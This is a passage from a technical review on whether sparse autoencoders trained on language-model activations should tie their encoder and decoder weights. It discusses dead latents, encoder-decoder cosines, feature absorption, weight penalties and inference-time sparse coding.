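Mendoza-Smith suggests why the tied SAEs with restricted columns had few dead latents. If a latent's decoder column lines up with something the SAE has failed to reconstruct, its encoder row uses the same coordinates, so the latent responds to it immediately. The same argument should apply to ordinary tied SAEs. An untied latent can have a useful decoder column but an encoder row that never activates the latent on the inputs where the column would help. The argument isn't conclusive, because the encoder takes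 in the whole activation, not just the part missing from the reconstruction, and the rest of the activation can still give a tied latent a negative input.

Brzozowski and Chung's results fit this argument, although their rule is looser than tying. It requires each encoder row to have a dot product of 1 with its decoder column. About 20% of the latents were dead in their standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, and adding the rule cut that to almost zero without resets or an auxiliary loss.

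Tying may therefore reduce the number of dead latents on the residual stream and increase it on MLP activations, but the evidence for both is thin. The evidence for the residual stream is a difference of about a dozen latents and the success of a related method, and the evidence for MLP activations is one unquantified remark about SAEs without a decoder bias. In practice, resetting dead latents or adding an auxiliary loss can make the difference unimportant.

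### Interpretability: no matched scores

Nobody seems to have published interpretability scores for tied and untied language-model SAEs that are otherwise the same. The scores from Cunningham and colleagues only cover tied latents, but their method shows how hard a small difference would be to detect.

They showed GPT-4 five text fragments that strongly activated a latent and asked it for an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token of ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The main comparison averages the scores of 150 latents for each design. If the spread among those five is typical, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 0.06,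 so the comparison could not reliably detect a smaller advantage for either design.

These averages also leave out latents that fire too rarely to score. An SAE could have half its latents dead and still get a high average from the rest, so interpretability comparisons should also include the number of live latents.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a higher interpretability score either. Cunningham and colleagues found similar interpretability across dictionaries of different sizes, including some with fewer latents than activation dimensions, although the small ones reconstructed worse. The untied SAE's lower reconstruction error on layer 3 of Pythia-70M is therefore weak evidence that its latents are easier to understand. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, as test loss does for other models, but didn't find a satisfactory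 one.

The closest to a direct test is by Mendoza-Smith, who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o to rate the coherence of each latent's top 15 examples from 1 to 5, without telling them which SAE the latent came from. The untied SAE averaged 3.59, and a tied SAE whose decoder columns each used 200 of the 512 coordinates averaged 3.72. With only 25 latents from each, the margin of error on the difference is about half a point, so the test could rule out only a large effect. Mendoza-Smith didn't include the ordinary tied SAE, and the restriction on the columns could have raised or lowered the ratings.

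The same paper may have some evidence on whether the two designs learn the same latents. It compares the sets of tokens on which latents fire. Only 5.8% of the ordinary tied SAE's latents had no close counterpart in the reference SAE, compared with 68% between two tied SAEs with different random seeds. The paper describes the reference as untied in one place and tied in another, so this result may not compare the two designs. If the reference is untied, tying changed the latents much less than a new random seed does.

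Toy models suggest that the main advantage of tying is resistance to absorption, which all of these scores could miss. A latent that has lost some of its inputs to another latent can still get a clear explanation and a high score. A useful experiment would be to train matched tied and untied SAEs on a language model and check whether each first-letter latent fires on every word that starts with that letter. This might show that tied SAEs are more interpretable despite their higher reconstruction error, but no published comparison seems to have tested it.

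## Measurements of how far trained encoders and decoders differ

Researchers have also looked for evidence on tying in the weights of untied SAEs. An untied encoder row can match its decoder column, so if training makes the two differ, tying them might make the SAE worse. The usual measure of how closely they match is the encoder-decoder cosine, which is 1 for every latent under tied weights. Two random vectors in n dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a typical deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.5 is far higher than chance would produce. The squared cosine is the share of the encoder row's squared length that lies along the decoder column. This share is only 25% at a cosine of 0.5 and 64% at 0.8.

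### Three latents for base64

Bricken and colleagues give one example to support their claim that similar features have encoder rows that are further apart than their decoder columns. In their SAE with 512 latents, a single latent seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, three latents covered the same strings: one fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on strings that decode to readable text. The three latents have similar decoder columns. Their encoder rows are also similar but point in more widely separated directions, which helps the SAE distinguish the three cases. Bricken and colleagues don't report the angles for these latents or how many other groups show the same pattern.

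For letters and digits, the example fits the theory of interference well, because a token made of digits should not activate the latent for letters. The third latent, for base64 strings that decode to text, is harder to interpret. Those strings are also full of letters, so the letters latent should fire on them too. None of its top examples contained such a string, but the letters latent may still fire on them too weakly to appear in top examples. If it does not fire on them at all, the tilt between the two latents' encoder rows is producing something very like absorption.

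### A median of 0.5 in a one-layer model

Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) describes an untied SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on the 2,048 MLP neurons of another one-layer language model. Among latents that fired on at least one token in 10,000, the median cosine similarity between encoder and decoder vectors was 0.5. The distribution seemed to have a large peak there and another near 0.75, which Nanda could not explain. He took the result as support for his view that the two vectors serve different purposes and should not be tied. A bug let the decoder columns drift away from length 1. This doesn't directly affect the cosine, which doesn't depend on length, but it may have changed what the SAE learned.

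Interference could produce a cosine this low, but it would take a lot of it. Suppose an encoder row cancels N rivals whose directions are perpendicular to one another, and each has a cosine of ρ with the latent's decoder column. The encoder-decoder cosine is then

$$\sqrt{1 - N\rho^2}$$

which equals 0.5 for one rival at 0.87 or twelve rivals at 0.25. A reader of Nanda's post measured the cosines between the decoder columns of the frequently firing latents and found a variance of 0.002, four times the value for random directions. The columns evidently do crowd together. But that variance corresponds to a typical overlap of only 0.045, and a latent would have to cancel about 375 rivals at that level to reach 0.5. If interference is the explanation, many latents must have much closer neighbours than average.

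The latents that Nanda left out are a reason not to read too much into differences between encoder and decoder weights. They made up about 60% of the SAE, and removing them barely affected reconstruction. Almost all their encoder rows pointed in nearly the same direction (97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average), while their decoder columns pointed in many different directions. An SAE trained with another random seed had a similar group, and the average encoder directions of the two groups had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Nanda thought this made it less likely that the group was purely a training artefact.

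A commenter suggested that these latents were slowly dying. The L1 penalty pushes a useless latent to fire as rarely as possible, so its encoder row turns towards a direction that leaves nearly all the data on the side where the latent is off. Many latents, including those in an SAE with another seed, can end up with the same direction because they are all trained on the same data. Their decoder columns are instead trained to do little damage on the rare occasions they fire, so there is no reason for the two vectors to match. This also explains why a new group formed around a different direction when Nanda trained an SAE whose weights had to be perpendicular to the shared one. Nanda found the argument persuasive. Bricken and colleagues had a similar group of rare latents, which they considered an artefact of training, and they found that longer training killed more of them.

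Even for latents that work, a low cosine between encoder and decoder may not mean that they behave differently from tied ones. The cosine weights every direction equally, while activations vary much more along some directions than others. For example, an encoder row might equal its decoder column plus an extra part of the same length that is perpendicular to every activation in the data, perhaps left over from random starting weights. The cosine would then be 0.71, but the latent would give the same values as a tied one. A better measure would be the correlation between the two vectors' dot products with real activations.

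### Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measured the cosine in two public collections of SAEs for much larger models. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, the average for a layer was about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B had clearly lower averages at every depth, but the paper plots these averages without giving numbers.

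Differences in dictionary size, initialisation or training could explain the gap between the two collections. The Llama SAEs have 32,768 latents and the Gemma SAEs 16,384, or about 8 and 4.6 latents for each dimension of the activation. A more crowded dictionary creates more interference to cancel and more opportunities for absorption, and either would lower the cosine. Liu and Deng don't report how the SAEs in either collection were initialised or trained, so a cosine of 0.8 could mean that the encoder and decoder vectors started out aligned and moved apart, or that they started unrelated and converged. The Gemma layers are also not fully independent evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports, citing the DeepMind interpretability team, that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same random seed.

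The dip in Gemma's early layers is also unexplained. Liu and Deng found latents tied closely to particular tokens, such as "short", to be common in both the early and the late layers of Gemma. These latents could absorb more general ones, but that alone may not explain why the cosine dips only in the early layers.

Liu and Deng argue that the encoder and decoder vectors carry different information. To support this with a second test, they compared encoder rows with the vectors the language model uses for input tokens, and decoder columns with the vectors it uses to predict output tokens. In Llama, encoder rows matched coherent groups of tokens mostly in the early layers, and decoder columns mostly in the later ones. However, Llama has separate vectors for input and output tokens, so even a tied latent could score differently on the two comparisons. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for both,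 and there the two comparisons gave nearly the same result, despite an average cosine of 0.8 between encoder and decoder vectors. On Gemma-2-9B, 25.2% of latents passed the encoder test and 25.6% passed the decoder test, though these were not necessarily the same latents.

### Where the reports of two groups come from

Liu and Deng describe the difference between encoder and decoder as bimodal, meaning that latents fall into two groups, and cite a 2025 workshop paper by Brzozowski. Their own plot shows averages and quartiles for each layer, so it cannot show whether there are two groups.

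The idea goes back to Huben's post *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, which compared the latents of two SAEs rather than the encoder and decoder of one. For each latent in one SAE, Huben took the highest cosine similarity with any latent in a larger SAE. These values peaked near 0.3 and 1. Huben speculated that the latents near 1 were real features and the others were dead latents or noise.

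Brzozowski and Chung connect that finding to the encoder and decoder of a single latent. Their "alignment score" is bimodal in public SAEs for Pythia-70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In an SAE trained on Pythia's MLP activations, the score correlated at 0.65 with Huben's measure. The larger SAE consistently missed the latents with low scores, and the best latents scored close to 1.

The score appears to be the dot product of a latent's encoder row and decoder column, which their training method fixes at 1. If so, it is a poor measure of the angle between the two vectors, because a longer encoder row can offset a wider angle. For example, an encoder row of length 2 and a decoder column of length 1 have a dot product of 1 when their cosine is 0.5. The commenter on Nanda's post had noticed a similar split in a plot by Bricken and colleagues. Latents that fired frequently had dot products close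 to 1, while those of rare latents were spread widely around zero. The two groups are therefore probably latents that work and latents that failed. Nanda's peaks at 0.5 and 0.75 must have another cause, because he had already removed the rare latents.

### Whether the differences return with another seed

If the part of an encoder row that differs from its decoder column were noise, it should change with the random seed. Paulo and Belrose came close to testing this. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They then paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7, and found that only 42% of latents were shared.

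The two kinds of similarity were strongly correlated, so a latent whose decoder column reappeared in the other SAE usually had an encoder row that reappeared too. These similarities compare encoder rows with encoder rows and decoder columns with decoder columns. The paper doesn't report the encoder-decoder cosine within a latent, which would help show whether encoders differ from decoders systematically or randomly. If a latent has the same decoder column in both SAEs, an encoder-decoder cosine of a in each, and encoder rows that are otherwise random, the two rows will have a cosine of about a². This is 0.64 for a = 0.8 and 0.25 for a = 0.5, both too low to count as shared. Shared latents with encoder-decoder cosines well below 0.84 would therefore show that the differences are systematic. However, the SAEs started with each decoder as the transpose of its encoder, so the cosines may have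 stayed high.

Systematic departures would not have to be useful ones, as the rare latents in Nanda's SAEs show.

### From "they differ" to "they should differ"

A difference between the encoder and decoder is a reason not to tie them only if it lowers the training loss and the lower loss brings the latents closer to the language model's features. An extra part of the encoder that never affects the latent's value does not lower the loss, while absorption lowers the loss without bringing the latents closer to those features. When a reader raised Nanda's median of 0.5 in the comments on *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, Chanin replied that absorption also makes the encoder and decoder differ.

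The cosine does little to distinguish the cases in the earlier sections. The dot product doesn't distinguish them either, because every encoder row in the table has a dot product of 1 with its decoder column.

| What the encoder row does | Encoder row | Decoder column | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels a rival feature at cosine 0.6 | (d₁ − 0.6 d₂)/0.64 | d₁ | 0.80 |
| Turns the parent off when the child is present | p − c | p | 0.71 |
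| Detects only the child, while the decoder adds both | √2 c | (p + c)/√2 | 0.71 |
| Ignores the mean direction u | 1.25 v | 0.6 u + 0.8 v | 0.80 |

A lower cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder doesn't distinguish absorption from correct cancellation of interference. If three perpendicular children have each absorbed the same parent p, and only one child occurs at a time, the parent's encoder row is p − c₁ − c₂ − c₃. Its cosine with p is 0.5, the same as for a latent that correctly cancels twelve rivals that each have a cosine of 0.25 with it.

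*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that encoder rows must turn away from typical activations to keep latents sparse, while decoder columns hold the content that the latent adds. The last row of the table, where v is a direction perpendicular to u, illustrates this explanation. Turning away doesn't seem strictly necessary, since a lower encoder bias can also offset a constant input, but a bias cannot adjust if the activation's component along the mean direction varies between inputs. Researchers could test the explanation by removing the mean direction from both vectors and measuring the cosine again. The explanation doesn't seem to account for the rare latents, whose shared direction Nanda found to be unrelated to the average activation.

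To tell cancellation from absorption, a researcher could start by comparing e_i·d_j with d_i·d_j, the value a tied encoder would give, for pairs of latents i and j. If e_i·d_j is much smaller, latent i is suppressing its response to latent j. In the base64 example, the letters latent should suppress its response to the digits latent. In the absorption example from Gemma 2 2B, the "starts with S" latent would suppress its response to the latent for "short".

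That still doesn't show whether the suppression is correct. In the absorption example with parent p and child c, the two decoder columns have a cosine of 0.71. For those columns, the formula for a cancelling encoder gives exactly p − c and √2 c, the rows of the absorbing SAE. Absorption is therefore perfect cancellation for the wrong decoder columns, and two real features with a cosine of 0.71 could lead to identical weights. The activations may not distinguish these cases either. If the data contain only p and p + c, they are equally consistent with a parent that has an optional child and with two overlapping features that never occur together.

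Independent knowledge of when a latent should fire can show whether suppressing it is a mistake. For example, we know from spelling that a "starts with S" latent should fire on "short", and that a latent for letters should stay off on digits. Researchers could take the latents with the lowest encoder-decoder cosines, find the latents that each one suppresses, and use known labels to count how often the suppression causes a miss. Nobody seems to have published such a count. Paulo and Belrose looked for absorption in their MLP SAEs and found none, but they caution that the test was developed mostly on residual-stream SAEs.

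A cosine near 1 between the encoder row and the decoder column would not prove that the latents are right, because hedging moves both in the same way.

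## Partial ties: shared starting weights, weight penalties and replaced encoders

The encoder and decoder can be related without sharing one matrix. Their weights can start out equal and then diverge, or a penalty can make them more similar during training. A researcher can also discard the trained encoder and keep only the decoder.

### Starting from the same directions

Tied initialisation, in which each encoder row starts as a copy of its decoder column, matters because of what happens the first time a latent fires. Suppose an activation x has length 1, and a latent with a unit encoder row reads 0.2 from it. If no other latent is on and d is the latent's unit decoder column, the squared error is

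$$\lVert x - 0.2\,d\rVert^2 = 1.04 - 0.4\,(d\cdot x)$$

If the decoder column d equals the encoder row, d·x is also 0.2 and the error falls from 1 to 0.96. If d is an unrelated random direction, d·x is usually close to zero and the error rises to about 1.04. In that case, training lowers the latent's value on the inputs that activate it. Training also turns d towards those inputs, but the latent may die before d aligns with them.

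Gao and colleagues name tied initialisation and an auxiliary loss as their two main methods for preventing dead latents. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. With both methods, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. In an ablation on GPT-2 Small, with 2 million latents and 32 active, most of the improvement came from combining the two. With either method, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. They plot these curves but give no percentage for tied initialisation alone. In another ablation, with about 128,000 latents, tied initialisation also substantially improved reconstruction.

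Because many latents fire at once and their contributions add up, Gao and colleagues scale the copied encoder rows so that the first reconstructions are as long as the inputs. The required factor shrinks as k, the number of active latents, grows, at a rate between 1/√k and 1/k. In an extremely wide SAE, some k of the random decoder columns will point almost exactly along any input. Unit-length encoder rows would then produce about k times the input, and scaling them by 1/k would make the reconstruction almost perfect before any training. In practice, this scaling made no difference when the encoder and decoder directions were tied and hurt slightly when they were not, so the benefit of copying the rows comes from their directions.

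Gao and colleagues note that Conerly and colleagues presented the same strategy in Anthropic's April 2024 update. Anthropic also used it when replicating results on Gated and TopK SAEs. The January 2025 recipe by Conerly and colleagues draws the decoder's entries uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n and sets

$$W_e = \frac{n}{m}\,W_d^{T}$$

For random columns of this size, W_dW_dᵀ is roughly m/(3n) times the identity matrix. The factor n/m cancels the m/n, so without biases or a nonlinearity the SAE would return about a third of its input at any width. If the target output differs from the input, the recipe is to draw the encoder and decoder matrices separately.

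Tied initialisation has since become a standard setting. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, report that the default SAEs in SAEBench use it, along with unit-length decoder columns.

Starting with tied weights offers much of the benefit that full tying should have according to Mendoza-Smith's argument about dead latents, since each latent starts out responding to the direction it writes. The encoder can still learn to cancel interference later, but it can also learn absorption. In the earlier example with a parent and a child feature, the faithful solution has equal encoder and decoder directions, and the loss falls continuously as the SAE moves from there towards absorption. Training would therefore move an SAE away from the right features even if it started with tied weights at exactly those features.

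### How a weight penalty can align two matrices

A weight penalty acts throughout training. In its usual L2 form, it adds the squared length of every encoder row and decoder column to the loss, multiplied by a small coefficient. For a latent with encoder row e and decoder column d,

$$\lVert e\rVert^2 + \lVert d\rVert^2 = \lVert e - d\rVert^2 + 2\,e\cdot d$$

Penalising both lengths equally is therefore the same as penalising the distance between the two vectors, plus twice their dot product.

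Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, use the matrix version of this identity and prove a much stronger result for autoencoders without a nonlinearity. Their simplest case has one encoder weight, one decoder weight and one data point. If the data point is 2 and the penalty coefficient is 1, the loss is

$$4\,(1 - w_d w_e)^2 + w_e^2 + w_d^2$$

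The reconstruction depends only on the product of the weights. Weights of 3 and 0.25 have a product of 0.75 and a penalty of 9.06, while two weights of 0.866 have the same product but a penalty of only 1.5. The loss is lowest when both weights are 0.866. Their product is 0.75 instead of 1 because the penalty also shrinks the reconstruction.

For matrices, their Transpose Theorem states that W_e = W_dᵀ at every critical point, meaning every setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. To see why, let X hold the activations as columns, let λ be the coefficient, and define C = (I − W_dW_e)XXᵀ, which measures what the autoencoder has failed to reconstruct. Kunin and colleagues show that at a critical point C is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Setting the two gradients to zero then gives

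$$\lambda W_e = W_d^{T}C, \qquad \lambda W_d^{T} = W_e C$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$(W_e - W_d^{T})(C + \lambda I) = 0$$

All the eigenvalues of C + λI are at least λ, so the matrix is invertible and the difference between W_e and W_dᵀ must be zero. In a test on 20-dimensional artificial data with 10 latents, this penalty brought W_e and W_dᵀ closer together, while training with no penalty or with a penalty on the product W_dW_e did not.

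Equal matrices still don't determine the individual features. The theorem allows any rotation of the latents within the space they span, because rotation changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) gives each latent a different penalty. The encoder and decoder matrices are still transposes of each other at every critical point, but each latent in use must now match one principal component, a direction of greatest remaining variance.

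### Why the theorem doesn't carry over

A ReLU SAE breaks the theorem's most important assumption, which is that the autoencoder is linear. A linear autoencoder can replace two overlapping directions with a perpendicular pair that spans the same plane. Its reconstruction is just as good, because that depends only on the plane, and there is no longer any interference to cancel. A sparse autoencoder that did this would often need two active latents where one had been enough, so the sparsity penalty can keep latents at overlapping directions, where a separate encoder is useful. Each ReLU latent also learns only from the inputs that activate it, so no single matrix C describes the error for all of them. Kunin and colleagues also assume that there are no more latents than dimensions, although the proof of this theorem doesn't need that.

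When decoder columns have unit length, their total squared length is constant, so the weight penalty affects only the encoder, as Jedryszek and Crook point out. The penalty can still pull the encoder towards the decoder. A latent's encoder row can be written as e = a d + g, where d is its decoder column and g is perpendicular to d. The row's squared length is a² + ‖g‖², and g is the part that cancels interference. Because the penalty increases with ‖g‖, training preserves g only where it lowers the rest of the loss by more than g adds to the penalty.

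In the example of two features with cosine 0.6, full cancellation needs a g of length 0.75. Suppose the rival feature appears alone on a share q of inputs and the two features never occur together. If the latent's reading of its own feature stays at 1, the best fraction of g to keep is

$$t = \frac{0.36\,q}{0.36\,q + 0.5625\,\lambda_w}$$

where λ_w is the penalty coefficient. With λ_w = 10⁻⁴, the encoder keeps 98% of the cancellation for a rival that appears on one input in 100, but only 39% for one that appears on one in 10,000. A weight penalty is thus a soft tie that holds most firmly against rare rivals.

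The same penalty is probably too weak to prevent absorption of common features. The absorbing encoder rows, p − c and √2 c, have a total squared length of 4, compared with 2 for the faithful rows, so absorption raises the weight penalty by 0.0002. If the child appears on 5% of inputs and the L1 coefficient is 0.1, absorption lowers the L1 penalty by about 0.003.

### Weight penalties in trained SAEs

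Jedryszek and Crook first tried weight penalties on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Their SAEs had 1,568 latents for 784 pixels. They tested an L2 penalty with coefficient 10⁻⁵ and an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, with coefficient 10⁻³.

For each setup, Jedryszek and Crook trained three SAEs with different random seeds and counted the latents that reappeared. The looser count requires decoder columns to match with a cosine above 0.7. The stricter count follows Paulo and Belrose in requiring the encoder rows to match too. The stricter count includes only latents that Jedryszek and Crook call alive, meaning that their encoder-decoder cosine exceeds 0.1.

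| Start and decoder | Weight penalty | Decoder matches | Encoder and decoder both match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied start | none | 3.6% | 0% |
| Tied start, constrained decoder | none | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Untied start | L1 | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Tied start, constrained decoder | L1 | 51.6% | 14.1% |
| Untied start | L2 | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Tied start, constrained decoder | L2 | 42.9% | 22.5% |

The tied start and the decoder constraint always change together in the table, so we can't separate their effects. Together they account for nearly all the agreement between decoders. The penalty adds little to that agreement but makes encoders far more consistent, though only when combined with the other two changes.

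This suggests that much of the difference between encoder rows from different seeds was noise left over from initialization. Some MNIST pixels near the border are black in every image, so an encoder weight attached to one of them gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and never affects the latent. The weight would keep its random starting value unless a penalty shrank it. Language-model activations have no equivalent of these pixels, but they do have directions with very little variance, where the same thing could happen more weakly.

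The language-model tests used the layer 3 residual stream of Pythia-70M and kept tied initialisation and unit-length decoder columns, so any difference comes from the penalty. In TopK SAEs, an L2 coefficient of 10⁻⁴ raised the strict share of matching latents from under 2% to about 35%, but it also left most latents dead. At 40 active latents per input, the SAE had 16,384 live latents without the penalty and 1,699 with it. The number of matching latents therefore roughly doubled, from at most about 330 to about 600, although their share rose more than tenfold.

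Jedryszek and Crook then tested steering, which means adding a latent's decoder column to the residual stream while the model writes. They sampled 300 live latents from each SAE and tried those with a valid explanation on three prompts each. GPT-5.1 judged whether the text had moved towards the explained concept. Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) without the penalty and 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it. The SAE with the penalty had fewer attempts because only 185 of its 300 latents had valid explanations, while all 300 did in the other SAE. Counting the missing attempts as failures would lower its success rate to 8.0%, too close to 6.3% to show a difference. Among latents with explanations, interpretability scores were about the same in both SAEs.

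Jedryszek and Crook report that penalised SAEs often lie on the Pareto frontier of SAEBench scores, meaning that no other SAE in the comparison beats them on every measure. One measure is how well the language model predicts text from the reconstructions. The paper plots normalised scores instead of listing reconstruction errors, so it is hard to judge how much losing 90% of the latents worsens reconstruction.

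They suspect that an SAE trained with about 1,500 latents and no penalty would learn similar features, but they didn't train one. Without that comparison, the result is better evidence for a smaller dictionary than for aligned weights. The penalty also didn't align weights consistently. It produced a cluster of latents with high encoder-decoder cosines in TopK SAEs, but lowered the cosines in BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs.

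### Keeping the decoder and replacing the encoder

After training, any sparse coding method can use the decoder as a list of directions. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from 2024, calls this inference-time optimisation. Like the orthogonal matching pursuit in Mendoza-Smith's test, it picks latents one at a time by their decoder columns and adjusts the values of those already chosen after each pick. The user sets L0 by deciding how many picks to allow.

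An example with three unit directions, d₁, d₂ and d₃, 120 degrees apart shows what this adds. Without a bias, no encoder row for the first latent, tied or untied, can give 1 on all three of d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃. A pursuit that recalculates all the chosen values gives the first latent a value of 1 on each of these inputs. On d₁ + d₂, it picks d₁ first. The remainder points mostly along d₂, so it picks d₂ next and solves for the two values together, obtaining 1 and 1. On d₁ + d₃, it chooses d₁ and d₃ instead. The pursuit can adjust the value for d₁ according to which other directions it has chosen, which a fixed encoder row cannot do.

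Google DeepMind tested a faster approximation, gradient pursuit, on SAEs for the MLP activations of a one-layer language model. At equal L0, it recovered significantly more of the language model's loss than the original encoders did. Results were similar at other sites and in larger models. The post shows these gains only in plots, but in Mendoza-Smith's test the same kind of replacement cut the untied SAE's error by 21% at equal L0.

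Part of the gain could come from how L0 counts latents. Google DeepMind notes that SAE encoders often leave many latents weakly active, which raises L0 without improving the reconstruction much. Shrinkage also contributes. Gao and colleagues kept each encoder's choice of active latents and optimised only their values, which noticeably reduced the error for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The ReLU values tended to rise, as expected after an L1 penalty. The TopK values changed less and showed no such bias, but their error still fell, so one-step encoders evidently get some values wrong even without shrinkage.

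The effect on interpretability is less clear. Google DeepMind inspected a few latents by hand and found no obvious difference. For one interpretable latent, the two methods agreed closely when the feature was strongly present, but their weak activations were barely correlated. The weak activations could be noise, or one method could be detecting real but faint features that the other misses. Google DeepMind therefore doesn't recommend the method as a direct replacement for SAE encoders.

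Inference-time optimisation also lets researchers compare decoders without their encoders. Google DeepMind found that a decoder trained with about 100 active latents gave better results at 20 active latents than one trained with 20. Heavy sparsity pressure apparently damages the learned directions. Absorption may be one reason, since it gets worse as the sparsity penalty rises.

### The amortisation gap

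O'Neill and colleagues define the amortisation gap as the difference between the best sparse code for each input and the code that a one-step learned encoder returns. They prove that this gap cannot be zero. For a ReLU encoder without biases, a zero gap would require latent i to equal the strength of feature i when only that feature is present, so e_i·d_i = 1. Latent i must be zero when only another feature j is present, so e_i·d_j cannot be positive. When both features are present, latent i must still equal the strength of feature i, so e_i·d_j must be exactly zero. This holds for every pair, so W_eW_d would have to be the identity matrix, which is impossible with more features than dimensions.

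This argument applies whether the encoder is tied, initialized as the decoder's transpose, or trained under a weight penalty. Those choices affect which encoder training finds, but all the candidates belong to the same limited family. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* adds that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. A measured gap can therefore result from poor training as well as the limit the theorem describes.

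On artificial data with the true decoder fixed, O'Neill and colleagues found that inference-time optimisation matched the true latent values even better than an encoder with a hidden layer did. The encoder also affects what the decoder learns. When training had to find the decoder as well as the latent values, full sparse coding and encoders with a hidden layer recovered the true directions about 10% better than the SAE did.

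The GPT-2 test trained a new dictionary for each method, so it doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. The ordinary SAE had a normalised error of 0.061 with about 36 active latents. The encoder with a hidden layer had a lower error, 0.055, with only 31 active latents, but 22% of its latents were dead, compared with 11% of the SAE's. The iterative method had an error of 0.070 with about 19 active latents after tiny values were removed, and it needed 100 optimisation steps per batch. That error is hard to compare with the other two because fewer latents were active. Only the encoder with a hidden layer scored higher on interpretability than the SAE.

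Some later methods drop the learned encoder. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds its dictionary from stored activations of the language model and uses matching pursuit to express new activations as sparse combinations of them. Each direction is labeled with the prompt and token it came from. In *SynthSAEBench*, the Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructed well but matched the true features poorly, which is a reason not to judge these methods by reconstruction. Google DeepMind considers this kind of failure less likely when the decoder comes from an ordinary SAE, because the iterative method then doesn't affect the directions.

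Pursuit methods cancel interference by repeated subtraction, so they don't need a separate encoder matrix. A tied SAE's decoder could gain more from inference-time optimisation than an untied one's, because the tied encoder cancelled less interference. Nobody seems to have run the same pursuit on matched tied and untied decoders. If the two decoders reconstructed equally well at equal L0, the higher reconstruction error of tied SAEs would come from the encoder alone. If the tied decoder did worse, tying would also have harmed the learned directions.
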